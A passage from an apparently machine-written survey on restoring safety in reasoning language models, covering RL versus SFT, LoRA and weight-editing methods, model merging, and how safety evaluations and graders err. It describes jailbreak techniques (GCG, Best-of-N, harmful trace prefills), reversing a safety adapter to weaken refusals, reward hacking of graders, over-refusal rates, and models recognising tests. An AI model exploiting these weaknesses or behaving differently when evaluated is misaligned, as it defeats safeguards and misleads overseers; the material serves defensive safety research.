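| R1-Distill-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| R1-Distill-7B | RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
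| Qwen3-8B | RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

RL also raised Granite's average AttaQ score by a little over 0.05, but the researchers report reasoning results only for the other two models.

RL made both models in the table safer than SFT did, but its advantage in reasoning is much less clear. The largest gap on either AIME test, 2.6 points, is less than one problem out of 30, and SFT did better on GPQA with Qwen3-8B. Most of the serious damage to reasoning came from the other two SFT datasets, so these results are stronger evidence against using poor data than against SFT itself.

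To explain RL's advantage, the researchers looked at the words with which a model reconsiders its reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively". At each one they measured the entropy of the next token,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47. High entropy means that the reasoning could go several ways. The researchers made the original, SFT and RL versions of the R1-Distill model follow the same text, so that the figures would be comparable. On unsafe prompts the average was 0.24 bits for the original model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On AIME 2024 it was 3.12, 2.73 and 3.00.

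On this account, RL stops the model from exploring harmful ideas but leaves it free to explore mathematical ones, whereas SFT restricts both. But the SFT model scored slightly better on AIME 2024 than the original, so its lower entropy on math problems did no visible harm. Entropy also measures only how certain the model is of its next step, so it would also be low in a model that was certain to comply with a harmful request.

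The study has other gaps. All of the STAR-1 prompts are harmful, and the researchers did not test whether RL increased over-refusal. AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model that had only become more reluctant to answer would score well on it. The models could still answer mathematics problems, but they might have refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

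The researchers acknowledge that the reward model's biases may affect the results. AttaQ's scorer is also a preference model, and it could score the same supportive tone highly whether or not the content is safer. However, RL's lead over SFT was larger on AIR-Bench, which GPT-4o judged, so a shared bias towards that tone probably doesn't explain all of it. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

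Other experiments do not support a general advantage for RL. The table gives average scores on four reasoning benchmarks from Chen and colleagues, along with the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused after GRPO.

| Model | Original (%) | SFT, STAR-1 (%) | SFT, ThinkSafe (%) | GRPO (%) | Refused after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 0.8 |
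| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 2.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 67.5 | 6.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 63.3 | 25.6 |

GRPO preserved reasoning less well than ThinkSafe in all four models, and less well than STAR-1 in three. It made R1-Distill-8B much safer, but the model's reasoning score fell by more than 4 points and its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent. Plain GRPO also had little advantage over SFT on STAR-1 in the SAVeR² experiments, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.8 per cent for general ability after GRPO and 61.5 per cent after SFT.

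Other parts of the training may matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, whose reasoning average was 45.0 per cent before training. The average rose to 45.7 with GRPO and fell to 44.0 with ThinkSafe. They then replaced ThinkSafe's ordinary loss on harmless prompts with a KL term that kept the model close to its original token probabilities. This raised ThinkSafe's average to 45.5, close to GRPO's, and also made the model safer.

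SAVeR² protects reasoning more directly. Its training mix includes mathematics and coding tasks, and it compares the weight update that would improve safety, g_s, with the one that would improve reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it changes the safety update to

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety update is (3, −1), and the reasoning update is (0, 2). The safety update would lower the second weight, while the reasoning update would raise it, so the formula removes the safety update's change to that weight, leaving (3, 0). This guarantees no harm to reasoning only for very small steps, and only on the reasoning tasks in the training batch.

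Sun and colleagues say that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the 7-billion-parameter model became worse at programming. Its score on the LiveCodeBench benchmark fell from 39.8 per cent before training to 33.7 per cent after it, or ten fewer problems solved out of 166. The method did preserve the model's performance in mathematics, where it scored 93.1 per cent on MATH-500 with the correction and 90.6 per cent without it.

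### Learning to recover from a bad start

Most of these methods start every response from the prompt, so the only mistakes the model encounters in training are its own. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, found that reasoning models tend to continue in whatever direction a trace begins. When the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model continued from the first 200 words of the 1.5-billion-parameter version's traces, its share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 72.2 to 35.1 per cent. The small model's share rose from 14.0 to 51.1 per cent when it continued from the large model's traces.

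The RECAP method makes the model continue from flawed reasoning during RL. For half of the safety prompts, the reasoning trace begins with up to 500 words from another model, which lead towards complying with harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Training changes only the probabilities of what the model writes after those words. The reward depends on the final answer, so to score well the model has to depart from the reasoning it was given.

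One of the paper's examples is the question of how to kill a Python process. The supplied trace begins with the claim that the question is unsafe and the model should refuse. After ordinary RL, the model follows the trace and refuses, while after RECAP it continues from the same words to ways of stopping the process, including Ctrl+C, and answers the question.

The researchers trained on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 3,000 math problems. The table gives results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. SFT and ordinary RL used the same prompts. The RL algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose responses all fail or all succeed.

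| Test | Original (%) | SFT (%) | Ordinary RL (%) | RECAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe | 57.8 | 73.5 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| StrongREJECT with a harmful start, safe | 45.1 | 57.5 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 24.4 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| XSTest harmless prompts, helped | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500, correct | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2024, solved | 70.0 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

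The improvement on WildJailbreak is the most useful result, because those prompts had no supplied trace. RECAP also avoided the over-refusal that ordinary RL caused. The mathematics scores are less informative about safety training, since most of the training prompts were mathematics problems.

Giving the model safe beginnings instead of unsafe ones made it less safe than ordinary RL did, probably because it could earn the reward just by continuing from them. Using unsafe beginnings for every safety prompt was also worse than using them for half, because the model got no practice at starting well by itself.

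This robustness is particularly useful in an open-weight model, since anyone running it can write the beginning of its trace. Peng and colleagues also tried replacing the entire trace with a harmful one, so the model could write only the answer. The RECAP model still responded safely 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent after ordinary RL.

### What RL costs to run

RL usually needs much more compute than SFT because the model has to keep generating responses while it trains. At 16 responses per prompt, one pass through RECAP's 5,000 prompts requires 80,000 responses, each possibly thousands of tokens long. Peng and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 64 for a 14-billion-parameter one, while the 45-minute SFT run on STAR-1 used eight smaller GPUs.

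Lee and colleagues provide a direct comparison on Qwen3-0.6B. The safety figure averages three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Method | Hours, including data generation | Safety average (%) | Reasoning average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.7 | 44.0 |
| ThinkSafe with the KL term | 3.45 | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |

GRPO took about seven times as long as ThinkSafe and left the model less safe. The model was very small. A better reward might have improved GRPO's result, but GRPO would still have had to generate responses throughout training.

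Grading adds to the compute needed when each response requires several scores from a large model, as in SAVeR². For models of up to 14 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues trained on eight H200 GPUs for at most 160 steps. For DeepSeek-R1, they used 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 500 steps.

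## Can a small change to the weights restore safety?

Restoring safety may require changing only some of a model's weights. A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, and refusal seems to depend on a few directions, or patterns across that list. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one such direction from a chat model's weights stopped it from refusing harmful requests. If refusal is this concentrated, a small change could restore it and leave reasoning mostly intact.

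### Training one direction per matrix

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this idea on three R1-Distill models: the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen versions and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. In their notation, LoRA changes a weight matrix W to

W' = W + (α/r)BA,

where r is the rank and α sets the scale. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. At rank 1, B is a single column, so the addition can move the layer's output along only one direction. An up-projection matrix in the 14-billion model has 13,824 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 70.8 million numbers. At rank 1, B and A together have 13,824 + 5,120 = 18,944, which is 0.03 per cent as many.

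The researchers trained on DirectRefusal, where every refusal follows the same one-line trace. They compared five passes of full fine-tuning with ten passes of rank-1 LoRA on the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge answers to harmful requests from StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and tested reasoning with AIME 2024, GPQA and two programming benchmarks.

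Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion one at AIME, while the 7-billion one improved a little.

Full fine-tuning had also changed the weights in many more directions. The researchers measured this with the stable rank,

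‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²,

which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if the whole change lies along one direction and 50 if it is spread evenly over fifty. For full fine-tuning of the 14-billion model, it was roughly 40 to 100 in most layers.

Further tests on that model looked for the smallest change that would work:

- Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA.
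- Training only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP layer, worked as well as training all three, and better on the programming tests. Training only the down-projection was clearly worse.
- Training only layers 17 to 32 of the 48 did about as well as training them all on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on programming. Early or late layers alone did worse.

The smallest of these setups trains about 303,000 numbers in a model with more than 14 billion.

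Some of rank 1's advantage may come from its larger scaling factor, α/r. Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept α at 16, so the factor was 16 at rank 1 but only 4 at rank 4. DirectRefusal is an unusually simple target, and LoRA may change a model too little when the safety traces are more varied. This is one possible reason that ThinkSafe did so little for R1-Distill-1.5B.

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning may have been over-refusal rather than lost ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming problems unless the test began the answer for them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which Lee and colleagues did for their LoRA-trained models. They also left out jailbreaks, arguing that these usually require defences beyond safety fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that LoRA can teach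 a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but not that the model will still refuse when those requests are disguised.

### Why a low rank might protect reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified model in which each task is a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. One matrix stands for the capability to be preserved and another for safety, and the two use separate sets of directions.

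With full fine-tuning, the model learns the safety task perfectly but loses the old capability. The safety data contains faint noise along the directions that this capability uses. Weights that respond to the noise only add error, so training eventually removes them, which also removes the capability.

LoRA can't change so many directions. If its rank r is at least the rank that safety needs, it learns the safety task first and spends any surplus rank on deleting the capability's strongest directions, one for each unit of surplus. Apart from a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks, the resulting error on the old task is at most

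C · Δ / D,

where Δ is the surplus rank, D is the stable rank of the capability's matrix, and C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. Suppose safety needs one direction and the trainer chooses rank 4, so that Δ is 3. A capability spread evenly over 100 directions loses 3 per cent of C, but one spread over five loses 60 per cent.

The rank can also be too low. If safety were spread evenly over ten directions, a rank-1 change would leave at least 90 per cent of the error on the safety task. LoRA should therefore work best when safety depends on few directions and the capability depends on many.

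The researchers tested this prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, using three language-understanding tasks to measure its loss of capability. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. They argue that following instructions is less complex than reasoning, so it occupies fewer directions and any surplus rank harms it more.

That explanation has a gap. The study used rank 1 unless it stated otherwise. At rank 1 there is no surplus if safety needs even one direction, so the bound predicts almost no damage, however simple the capability is. The study also did not measure how many directions either capability occupies. The instruct model was much smaller than the reasoning models and belonged to an older family, and either difference could have affected the result.

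### Copying a safer version of the same model

Li and colleagues' method, SafeReAct, also uses LoRA but needs no example refusals. It relies on their view that reasoning training masks refusals without erasing them. As well as removing neurons, they tried showing R1-Distill-Llama-8B an example of a refusal in its prompt. This cut its harmful-response rate from 29 to 1 per cent on AdvBench and from 33 to 17 per cent on JailbreakBench, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88 to 77 per cent.

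The prompts show that the model can refuse, but a model might follow an example even if it had kept none of its old refusal behaviour. The neuron experiment is more direct evidence, although the researchers chose how many neurons to remove by checking safety on JailbreakBench, one of the two sets they used to report the result.

SafeReAct uses the pruned model as a guide. The steps are:

1. Find the weights that matter for reasoning but not for safety, and set them to zero in a copy of the model.
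2. Give the copy harmful requests, each followed by a reminder not to generate harmful content, and record its activations.
3. Train the full model so that its activations on the same requests, without the reminder, match those of the copy.
4. On about 1,000 reasoning examples, train the model to keep its original activations.

The training starts with all its weight on step 3 and ends with equal weight on steps 3 and 4. It uses LoRA at rank 16 and compares activations at every fifth layer. The 300 training steps fit on one A100 GPU.

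The table compares SafeReAct with SafeChain and circuit breakers, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful content so the model can't continue. Each cell gives the harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench, then accuracy on GSM8K, both in per cent.

| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33 / 88 | 2 / 85 | 27 / 63 | 0 / 87 |
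| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45 / 92 | 47 / 92 | 8 / 71 | 1 / 91 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 / 93 | 41 / 85 | 9 / 79 | 0 / 91 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 / 94 | 17 / 86 | 7 / 81 | 0 / 94 |

SafeReAct lowered MATH-500 scores by 1 or 2 points, and SafeChain lowered them by 9 to 15. SafeReAct also reduced the harmful-response rate of a medical model from 66 to 6 per cent and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 27 to 3 per cent. The medical model's score on medical exam questions fell by 3 points. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose by no more than 2 points, though the researchers counted only refusals that contained phrases from a fixed list.

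The safety gains are large and consistent, but the comparison probably overstates SafeReAct's advantage on reasoning. SafeChain did far more damage here than in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where it lowered an R1-distilled model's GPQA score by only about one point. The small drops in SafeReAct's own scores are also uncertain. In four runs on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the researchers varied a number that multiplies the whole training loss, and GSM8K accuracy ranged from 86 to 91 per cent. The Adam optimiser largely cancels such a change, so much of the spread is probably noise. The main table uses the best of the four runs. GSM8K and MATH-500 are also easy for these models, so a loss of ability on harder problems might not show up.

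The reminder in step 2 makes it harder to tell whether the pruned copy contributes anything. Training a model to behave as if it had read a reminder is close to what ThinkSafe does with its instruction to refuse, and it could work even without the pruned copy. Training with the reminder but without the pruning would test this.

### Editing the weights without training

If a small training run mainly strengthens one direction, a developer might skip the training and write that direction into the weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) does this for fine-tuned versions of a model whose original instruct version is still available.

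They run the instruct model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its activations at the end of each prompt. The average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction v. Each block of the network gets its own direction in the main version of the method. The fine-tuned model's weight matrices W then change by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW).

The edit changes a layer's output from h to h + λ(v·h)v, where v is a unit vector along the safety direction. With λ at 0.2, a component of 5 along that direction becomes 6. If fine-tuning has erased the old refusals and the component is zero, it stays at zero, so the edit can only strengthen a signal that is still there.

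The change has rank 1 and can be stored as a LoRA adapter, so anyone can attach or remove it. The same adapter can be used on every model fine-tuned from the same base. Finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single GPU for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Han and Takahashi tested it on eight public models related to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They compared it with SafetyLock, which adds a safety direction to the activations while the model runs, and RESTA, which adds a much larger weight change. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

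| Version | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on cyber-misuse requests | Harmless requests accepted | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned models | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

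The adapter more than made up for the average loss of safety on harmful requests, with a small increase in over-refusal. The last column gives little information about side effects because half of that score comes from four-option questions, on which random guessing alone would bring the average to 12.5.

The side effects were worse in larger models. For models derived from Qwen3.5-27B, safety on harmful requests rose by 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless ones fell by 7.6, and knowledge and reasoning fell by 2.5. For models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, safety rose by only 1.3 points and acceptance fell by 4.4.

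The average also hides the fact that three of the eight small Llama models had lower overall scores with the adapter. One of them, Vikhr-Instruct, scored lower partly because of the choice of harmless prompts. The default set included prompts from the over-refusal and knowledge benchmarks, so subtracting their average steered the model away from answering such prompts. When ordinary instructions were used instead, acceptance rose by 1.2 points rather than falling by 4.8.

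Han and Takahashi state other limits. They used about 60 per cent of each benchmark's prompts to find the direction and tested on the rest, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of prompt. Three models judged each response by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of the items, and using a single judge could change a measured safety gain to a loss. The tests did not include attacks designed to defeat the adapter. Anyone who has the adapter can also weaken refusals by reversing the sign of λ.

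Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did test an optimised attack in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They used GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. They first applied an edit of the same form to a medical version of Llama 2 7B Chat. The attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time before the edit, 25 per cent after an edit using a direction from the medical model itself, and 4 per cent after one using a direction from the original aligned chat model. The aligned model therefore seems to be a better source for the direction than the model being repaired.

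Their full method, SPECTRA, tries to limit side effects by applying the edit only to the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. In symbols, the output becomes

h + α(r·Πh)r,

where r is the refusal direction and Π keeps only that part. The researchers expect the added term to be close to zero for harmless prompts. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, because a harmless question about medicines may produce activations much like those of a harmful one. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) had earlier used a rank-one edit to make aligned models refuse more harmful requests, and to re-align "uncensored" models by amplifying their own safety directions.

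None of these direction-editing experiments measured long mathematical reasoning. They support the idea that refusal is concentrated in a few directions, but they are weak evidence that editing those directions would preserve the abilities of a model like R1.

### Merging in weights from a safer model

RESTA is one of several methods that restore safety by adding and subtracting whole sets of weights. A developer subtracts the weights of an unsafe model from those of a safe one. The difference is called a safety vector, and the developer adds some of it to the model that needs repair. The models must have the same architecture, and the method works best if they also share a recent ancestor.

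In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) make the unsafe model by fine-tuning an aligned one on 1,000 harmful questions and answers. They scale the resulting vector to a tenth of the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the target model, then shrink it further in layers where the two changes overlap. On a coding version of Llama 3 8B, this cut unsafe responses from 80.2 to 4.6 per cent and lowered the HumanEval programming score from 69.5 to 66.5 per cent. The process took under seven minutes. DPO took about five hours and left the model less safe and worse at programming.

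They also tried it on a Japanese version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Unsafe responses to 200 dangerous questions fell from 62.8 to 12.0 per cent, and scores on two Japanese language tests hardly changed. Neither test covered mathematics, so they did not measure the long reasoning that distinguishes this model.

Other methods merge even less. *LSSF* (2026) adds only the low-rank part of the safety vector, which is consistent with the hypothesis about directions. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers. It made a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on GSM8K less harmful than the original instruct model and slightly better at GSM8K problems than before the merge.

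Merging is much harder with a full reasoning model. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) combined R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained for safety. Their method keeps the safety model's changes to weights that strongly affect its performance on safety data, and the reasoning model's changes to weights with little immediate effect on reasoning data. It drops any weight in both groups. Counterintuitively, adding the reasoning model's low-effect changes to an ordinary model gave it much of the reasoning model's skill in their tests, whereas adding the high-effect changes broke it.

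| Model | Harmfulness on HarmBench (0–1) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained instruct model | 0.08 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.46 | 87.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Merged by simple addition | 0.40 | 62.2 | 42.8 | 6.7 |
| Merged with TIES | 0.02 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Merged with ReasonAny | 0.08 | 86.3 | 69.4 | 33.3 |

TIES, an established merging method, produced the lowest harmfulness score because the merged model's output was nonsense. The ReasonAny model matched the safety-trained model on harmfulness and preserved performance on school mathematics, but it solved only 10 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 18 for the original reasoning model. Testing only on GSM8K would have missed most of that loss.

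Merging may be difficult partly because the two models have different histories. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was built on a mathematics model whose weights already differed from those of the general Qwen2.5 model behind the instruct version. The differences between the reasoning and instruct models therefore come from mathematics pretraining as well as reasoning and safety training, and merging has to account for all three. LoRA avoids this problem because it starts from the finished reasoning model and doesn't need a second one.

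## How are these interventions evaluated?

A sound evaluation of late safety training measures how often the model responds harmfully to plain requests, how often it responds harmfully to disguised requests, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how much of its capability it keeps. Leaving out any of these measures can make a poor method look like the best one. The table gives results from Lee and colleagues for the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model after SFT on three datasets.

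| Training | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest (%) | Reasoning average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 49.7 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 0.6 | 32.6 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| STAR-1 | 3.5 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 26.5 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

A developer who tested only plain requests would choose DirectRefusal. The resulting model would refuse half the harmless prompts and still respond harmfully to a third of the disguised requests.

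Averaging the scores can hide over-refusal. On Qwen3-0.6B, DirectRefusal improved Lee and colleagues' safety average from 48.2 to 43.9 per cent (lower is better), even though that average includes over-refusal and the model now refused 83.6 per cent of the harmless prompts.

### The main tests

Several benchmarks test how models respond to plain harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests that break typical usage policies, and BeaverTails covers 14 categories of harm. HarmBench has 400 requests, sorted by subject and type, though researchers sometimes leave out the 100 about copyright. According to *Beyond SFT*, AIR-Bench covers 314 specific risks in four domains, and a higher score means a safer model.

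The same test can produce very different numbers depending on how researchers score it, so rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same scoring. On StrongREJECT, Yong and Bach counted any response that GPT-5 scored above 1, while Lee and colleagues counted any response that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

Researchers can test disguised requests with WildJailbreak's ready-made adversarial prompts or by running attack software on plain requests from HarmBench. FORTRESS covers two of the four measurements, with 500 dangerous prompts, many of them disguised, and 500 harmless ones. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts measure only over-refusal.

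A program can grade the answers to most of the usual reasoning tests, such as AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The standard measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Xue and Mirzasoleiman estimated it from eight attempts at each question.

### Safety graders and their errors

HarmBench's safety grader, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, labels each response as harmful or not harmful. StrongREJECT's grader gives a score from 0 to 1, and researchers often count anything above 0.5 as harmful. A general model such as GPT-4o can also grade responses if its prompt includes a definition of harm or a scoring guide.

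*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT graders on responses from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The StrongREJECT grader consistently counted fewer attacks as successful, but the gap varied between models, so changing the grader could change which of two models looks safer.

Researchers compare graders' verdicts with human labels to find out which grader is right. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four graders on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. They then had a model rewrite the responses as stories without changing the substance, and people who labelled the new versions gave the same verdicts as before.

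| Grader | Harmful missed (%) | Harmless flagged (%) | Harmful missed, as stories (%) | Harmless flagged, as stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| HarmBench | 12 | 22 | 36 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 10 | 70 | 4 |

With 50 responses of each kind, one more mistake adds 2 points, so the small differences mean little. But the HarmBench grader missed 18 harmful stories, compared with 6 of the originals. When Eiras and colleagues padded each response with harmless text before and after it, WildGuard missed every harmful one. A reasoning model's long trace might have a similar but milder effect if the grader reads it along with the answer.

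Both kinds of error affect the final score. If a model's true harmful-response rate is h, and the grader misses a share m of harmful responses and flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate is

h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f.

At its error rate on the original responses in the Eiras study, Llama Guard 3 would label 12 per cent of a perfectly safe model's responses harmful. Yet it labelled only 0.3 per cent harmful when grading the ThinkSafe version of Qwen3-8B on StrongREJECT. It must therefore make far fewer false alarms on that model's refusals than on the harmless responses in the Eiras study, so a grader's error rate on one set of responses may not apply to another.

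Smaller checks also differ in which error is more common. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, reports that its grader missed 3 of 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones. All 43 began with a refusal and then explained the danger or suggested an alternative, a form of refusal that many developers want. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the grader agreed with people on 234 of 270 responses, and in 26 of the 36 disagreements it missed a harmful response. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6 per cent by dividing 26 by all 270 responses, but the misses are about 13 per cent of the roughly 195 responses that people considered harmful.

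*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) used a majority vote of five graders, which matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 92.2 per cent of 500 responses. The annotators agreed with one another about as closely as they agreed with the graders, so many of the mismatches probably involve ambiguous responses.

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four graders with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks, covering four open models and five attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders did little better than guessing. The HarmBench grader, for example, was right 45 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58 per cent of the time on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. On some requests the graders were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement between them does not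 guarantee a correct grade.

These figures overstate the problem for ordinary evaluations because the researchers, to save effort, labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's grader had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Still, people judged only 1,437 of those 6,642 responses (22 per cent) to be harmful. If a grader flagged 40 per cent of a model's responses and only 22 per cent of those flags were right, the true rate of harmful responses would be about 9 per cent, plus any the grader had missed.

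### Using one grader for training and testing

Using the same grader to filter the training data and score the final test can hide failures. Suppose the grader tends to miss harmful advice told as a story. Those stories stay in the training data, the model learns to write more of them, and the grader then marks them safe in the final test. The measured rate of harmful responses falls, but users can still get the advice. RL adds the risk of reward hacking, because the model learns to repeat whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

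Lee and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard as ThinkSafe's filter but still used Llama Guard 3 for scoring. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that ThinkSafe's success depends on one grader's quirks, but the two graders could make some of the same mistakes. Having people label a random sample of the final responses would be a better check.

### Margins of error

Even with a perfect grader, a test with few prompts gives an imprecise result. For a measured rate p on n prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

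1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A 5 per cent harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts has a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be between about 2.6 and 7.4 per cent. The formula for this margin is unreliable for rates near zero. A model that gives no harmful responses to the 313 prompts could still have a true rate of almost 1 per cent.

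The best way to compare two models on the same prompts is to count the prompts on which their results differ. Suppose safety training fixes 12 harmful responses but introduces 4 new ones. The rate of harmful responses falls by 2.6 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the training had no real effect.

AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that solves half of them in a single run has a margin of error of about 18 points. Averaging over eight attempts removes much of the random variation in the model's answers, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics. With eight attempts, Lee and colleagues measured a fall from 74.2 to 72.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B after ThinkSafe, which amounts to 3 fewer correct answers out of 240.

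### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and researchers sometimes report the best one. This overstates the method's performance, because the highest score is usually partly due to chance. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and chance shifts each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will on average be 4.6 points above the checkpoints' true level. With five checkpoints the gap is 3.5 points, so a method with ten checkpoints would look about 1.1 points better than an equally good method with five.

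Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested a checkpoint after every pass through the training data, ten for LoRA and five for full fine-tuning. Their main comparison shows all of them, and the reasoning loss from full fine-tuning is too large to be explained by checkpoint selection alone. But they compared LoRA ranks using each rank's best combinations of safety and reasoning scores on the test sets, so luck could account for small differences between ranks. A fairer procedure would choose the checkpoint on separate prompts, then run the final tests once.

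### What fixed tests miss

Lee and colleagues sampled one response to each harmful request, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 versions of a request with random changes to its characters. Another uses a second model to rewrite the request after each failure.

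Repeated attempts give the grader more chances to raise a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, it has a 63 per cent chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts even when every attempt failed. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Persistent attacks are worth testing, but someone has to read the apparent successes to check that they are real.

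Most of these tests also consist of one request and one response, so they miss harmful instructions that an agent encounters partway through a long task. Harm may come from a combination of actions that each look harmless, and a grader given only the final message could miss it.

### Can open models recognise a test?

A model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, recognise evaluations. Each model judged whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5.

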